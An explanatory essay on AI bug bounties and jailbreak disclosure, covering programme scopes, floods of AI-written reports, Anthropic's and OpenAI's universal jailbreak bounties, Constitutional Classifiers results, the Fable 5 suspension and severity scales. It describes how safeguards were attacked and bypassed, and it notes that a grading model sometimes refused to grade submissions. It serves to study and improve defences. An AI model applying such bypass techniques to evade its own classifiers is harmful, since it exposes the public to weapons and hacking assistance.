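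Microsoft's bounty for Copilot, its AI assistant, covers two kinds of flaw specific to AI models. "Inference manipulation" means interfering with a model's answers without changing the model itself, and "inferential information disclosure" means extracting protected information through its answers. Under a May 2026 version of the rules, Microsoft offers up to $8,000 for either. SecurityWeek reported in February 2025 that the programme's overall maximum was $30,000. In the separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version in its office software, Microsoft pays for these flaws only at the two highest severity levels.

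| Programme | Accepts | Leaves out | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns | $7,500 |
| Google AI bounty, October 2025 | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive data or steal a model's parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment problems and other content issues | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
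| Microsoft Copilot bounty, May 2026 | Manipulated answers, information extracted through answers, conventional security flaws | Typically, flaws of low severity and flaws already known | $8,000 for the two AI-specific flaws |

The table's description of what Google accepts comes from Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. None of the three programmes lists bias against a group among the flaws it pays for.

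### Reports written by AI

A narrow scope also saves triage time, which became scarcer in 2026 as AI tools made it easy to write plausible reports of flaws that might not exist. In July, GitHub (2026) said its bounty program had a growing queue and that it wanted to reduce "noise". Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, linked the problem to AI. GitHub cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level. The reward for critical flaws dropped from $20,000 to $30,000 or more to a flat $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A permanent invitation-only tier still paid $30,000 or more.

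Google went further on 1 October, when it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, the process of building and distributing code, and its other bounties remain open. It expects to give an update in early 2027. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that the company had spent much of the year praising AI for finding real bugs. The tools that help experts find flaws also help other people send in guesses.

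A high share of invalid reports can overwhelm a programme. If each report takes an hour to check, the team spends two hours per valid report when half are valid, and twenty hours when only one in twenty is. For many software flaws, the team can save time by requiring a demonstration that a computer can run and rejecting any report whose demonstration fails. A similar check should work for the leaked email, since software can repeat the attack and see whether the message arrived.

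Harmful or biased answers are harder to verify because someone still has to judge them. Another model could do some of the judging, though it might miss the same problems as the model under test. Anyone with a chatbot can also generate many variations of a suspicious prompt. The large number of AI-written reports strengthens the companies' case for excluding flaws that are hard to verify, even serious ones.

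Companies can also pay more for better reports. An older version of Microsoft's Copilot rules offered up to $8,000 for a complete report and $800 for an incomplete one, and the newer version has three levels of quality. This seems fairer than paying by reputation, as GitHub's private tier does, because someone who has experienced a harm first-hand may have no record as a bug hunter. The lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original platform had no such record.

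### Invitations, secrecy and shared flaws

At its first AI event, an invitation-only one held in Tokyo in April 2025, Google received more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. In October 2025, TechRadar put Google's total rewards for flaws in AI products at just over $430,000. If that total includes the Tokyo event, nearly all the money went to people Google invited. Selected experts probably send fewer worthless reports, but a company that chooses its testers may pick people who look for the problems it already expects.

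OpenAI's 2023 rules required bug hunters to keep flaws confidential until its security team authorised their release. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted". She said the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when pay isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about any flaws OpenAI chose not to fix. OpenAI's 2025 policy is closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure, which protects users while the company works on a fix. But the policy doesn't fully answer Moussouris, because it sets no date for publishing flaws that are never fixed. It also covers only security flaws.

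A bounty's narrow scope can leave researchers without legal protection as well as without pay. Microsoft ran an invitation-only hacking event in March 2025 under its bounty's safe harbour policy, but a safe harbour tied to a bounty may not protect someone who tests for a harm the bounty excludes. Elazari Bar On had hoped that bounty contracts would protect people who audit algorithms. A company could extend safe harbour to all good-faith testing without paying for more reports. But a tester trying to extract dangerous information can look just like an attacker until they submit a report.

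Bounties are also poorly suited to flaws that affect several companies. The same attack may work on many models, but each company's programme covers only its own products. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who found such flaws and asked where to report them. They were often told to fill in several forms, each asking for different information. Of the twelve reporting systems in the survey, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the one from MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI, had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

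The proposed remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is an open-source form for reporting any kind of AI flaw, including social harms. The reporter first classifies the problem, which determines the questions that follow. Six fields are required. The system then produces a standard, machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to several developers and public databases at once. It also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even for someone who only wants to report it. Only one of the twelve existing systems gave such guidance.

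The design draws on advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who file reports wanted a short form, but those who receive them wanted enough detail to act on. Developers said, for example, that they need to know the model's version and whether the person used it through a website, the API or another company's product. Many existing forms ask only for the model's name.

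Longpre and colleagues make it easier to report a flaw just as GitHub and Google are trying to discourage bad reports. A form that sends each submission to five developers could leave five triage teams reading the same worthless report. Standard fields should help them filter reports and recognise duplicates, but FLARE-AI cannot require developers to investigate, pay for or fix the flaws reported to them.

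## Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's ordinary security bounty, like OpenAI's and Google's, excludes jailbreaks. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic pays for flaws in its code and infrastructure and asks people to report jailbreaks by email. But since 2024 it has run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first in August of that year, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as biological weapons or hacking. Testers had to apply for an invitation, and they attacked safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released so that the company could fix weaknesses before anyone exploited them in public.

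Paying a bounty for every jailbreak would have had no obvious end. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) quoted the view that all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent". Universal jailbreaks are rarer and more useful to an attacker. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a narrower jailbreak that gets an answer about one step may fail on the next.

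The programme also partly avoided OpenAI's objection that jailbreaks are hard to fix. Anthropic was testing safety classifiers, which a developer can retrain to catch a new attack without retraining the model itself.

Anthropic used a fixed list of harmful questions because "a wide range of topics" is too vague a condition for paying someone $15,000. A fixed list makes a claim much easier to check, but its length matters a great deal. If a technique had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would clear a list of ten about 11% of the time and a list of five about 33% of the time. Real questions are not independent, since a technique that works on one probably works on similar ones, but a shorter list is still easier to clear. If the test requires success on every question, a jailbreak that works on nine out of ten fails, even though it could still be very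 dangerous.

### The prototype and the public demo

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in the first round, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on artificial examples that Claude generated from a "constitution", a list of principles about which content to allow. The constitution allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. To succeed, participants had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody did.

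The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run. A model that refused everything would have done equally well, so the result meant little until Anthropic could get similar protection from a usable system. Anthropic revised the classifiers and tested them on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, within the margin of error, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

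For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of effort and more than 300,000 chats. All 339 got past the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who failed there. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

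Nobody cleared the last level for five days. Then four entrants did, and Anthropic had to decide what counted as "universal". It accepted the jailbreak of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team. It called another borderline because the entrant had fed the model parts of one answer and had substantially changed the prompt for some other questions. The other two entrants got answers to all eight questions, but not with a universal jailbreak. Judges can use a fixed list of questions to check whether the model answered, but they still have to decide whether different prompts use the same technique.

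Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, including $25,000 for two entrants who had won neither of the advertised prizes, and paid everyone else nothing. It gives no hourly figure, but dividing the total by the hours worked comes to about $15 an hour.

An automated grader used Claude to decide whether each answer was detailed enough to count, comparing it with one from an internal model that had no safeguards. The grader sometimes refused to grade dangerous material, which affected about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun. Most of the people affected tried again, and Anthropic regraded the two who had cleared seven levels but not the eighth. Because only four people finished, even one wrong grade could change the result.

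The grader also made the attackers' work easier by showing them at once whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could investigate users who kept triggering them and update the defences.

### What changed afterwards

The next bounty, in May 2025, offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic (2025) invited testers from the first round and accepted new applicants. On 22 May it moved the participants to a new private bounty on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had spotted on social media and forums. Anthropic's announcement gives no results for either round. By then the bounty was part of the company's case for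 releasing its models, and Anthropic lists it among the measures that meet its "ASL-3" standard, a set of stricter protections for more capable models.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Further testing had shown that attackers could get past the old system because it judged a user's input and the model's output separately. One weakness resembles a strategy that had worked in the public demo, so the demo probably influenced the new design, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

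The new main classifier reads both sides of the conversation together. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful attempts by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce the computing power needed, Anthropic added a lightweight first check, which looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal states and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. The whole system uses about 1% more computing power than running the model alone. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

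Testers then made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk flaw but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic calls this exercise red teaming and doesn't mention a reward, so it isn't clear how much the bounty contributed to the result.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI (2025) adopted much the same design for dangerous biology and chemistry. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, to answer ten safety questions, each in a new chat. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial success. Testers had to apply or be invited.

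A bounty for GPT-5 later in 2025 again used ten questions and a $25,000 reward. OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July 2026 it moved to a continuing private programme with a $50,000 reward and a secrecy agreement. A continuing programme is useful because a safeguard can fail long after a contest closes.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of any of these bounties, and the testers are not allowed to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, quote terms that put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the nondisclosure agreement. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether nobody won, somebody won and OpenAI fixed the flaw, or hardly anyone took part.

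### What an unclaimed prize shows

Even a published null result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic gives no statistical bound for its first round, but one can be calculated from the number of participants. If each of the 183 testers had the same chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − *p*)^183, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.6%. The result therefore puts the success rate below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence, for similar people making a similar effort, which averaged about 16 hours each.

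A rate of 1.6% would be far from safe, because if a hundred such people tried, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one would succeed. The true rate may be much lower, but the first round can't show that.

In the public demo, one of 339 entrants (about 0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. If each of the prototype's 183 testers had had the same chance of success, there would still have been a 58% chance that all of them would fail. If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it too would have ended with no winner.

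A bounty doesn't test a model against attackers who have more time, skill or computing power than the participants. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a stronger method of attack that the UK government's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026, a month after Anthropic reported its best results. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. OpenAI ran a bounty for the same model that month, and a lack of winners would have been poor evidence that GPT-5.5 was secure.

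Estimating the cost of a successful attack may be more informative. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers, did this for four models in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A prize that nobody wins cannot show such a clear difference between products. But whether a model withstands attacks also depends on who is attacking. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

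The terms of a bounty affect who takes part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote someone with relevant interests who was put off the GPT-5.5 bounty because "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". If the best attackers stay away, the safeguard looks stronger than it is. The company also decides whether a submission counts, often by criteria it doesn't publish, and it benefits if it can say that nobody won.

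The exercises are still useful. Thousands of hours without a success are decent evidence that casual attackers will struggle, and the demo's winners gave Anthropic specific weaknesses to work on. But an unclaimed prize doesn't prove that a model is safe to release.

### Claude Fable 5 and the narrow jailbreak

In June 2026 a jailbreak that would probably not have won any of these bounties led to a major model being taken off the market. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, which is extremely good at hacking, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Before the launch, government institutes, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's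 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. But CNAS reports, citing the model's documentation, that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Then researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

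Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the security executive who had criticised OpenAI's secrecy rules in 2023. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

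The government has said less about its reasons. According to CNAS, the administration described the finding as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. There is a reasonable case for caution, because three days after a launch nobody can be sure how much further a known bypass will go. Weaker models' success on the same examples shows that those examples were harmless, but it doesn't show what the technique could have gotten from Fable 5 on harder code.

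The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks is also less reliable for hacking. Building a weapon of mass destruction requires many correct answers, but one new flaw in widely used software may be enough for a serious attack. Finding flaws is also everyday work for the people who fix them. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block much of this work as a "safety margin", and it argues that the Amazon technique got past the classifiers only for requests within that margin. If every breach of the margin justified a recall, companies would have a reason to make their safety margins smaller.

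The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats Anthropic's statement that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The episode at least showed that a developer can fix a specific jailbreak within weeks, though the fix burdens users whose harmless requests are blocked and who get nothing in return.

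### A scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had no common way to say how bad the jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

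| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one narrow target | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already public |

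The assessor adds the scores to get an initial level, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Assessors may raise the initial level, for example if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless attack example of the sort found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

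Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in popular logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because the attacker would have gained something. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

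This is a sensible way to measure danger, though it would make a bounty harder to run. Unlike a software flaw, which remains until somebody patches it, a jailbreak may lose its value when a competitor releases a better model. Triage staff would have to compare each result with the other tools available that week. Choosing the comparison also gives the developer a lot of influence. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, Fable 5 offered no capability gain, so the jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0 on the company's own scale. The government might well have chosen a different comparison.

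CNAS proposes that government agencies assess jailbreaks. One of its four criteria, "depth", is missing from Anthropic's draft. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in a long conversation or an extended agent task. Under that criterion, the UK institute's progress on Fable 5 from single exchanges to agents would have counted as an increase in severity.

By the end of 2026 the industry was still discussing proposals for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a system modelled on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's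 criteria.

Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing a month later, call it markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. But the channel doesn't pay for reports, so it is a vulnerability disclosure programme rather than a bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report no results from it.

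The terms for biological and chemical weapons are nearly the reverse. Anthropic pays, but participants need its consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension rather than to the severity of the risks. They accept that some secrecy is easier to justify for weapons of mass destruction, where a published prompt could do great harm. They suggest confidentiality agreements that cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix, and tell governments and other affected developers about it.
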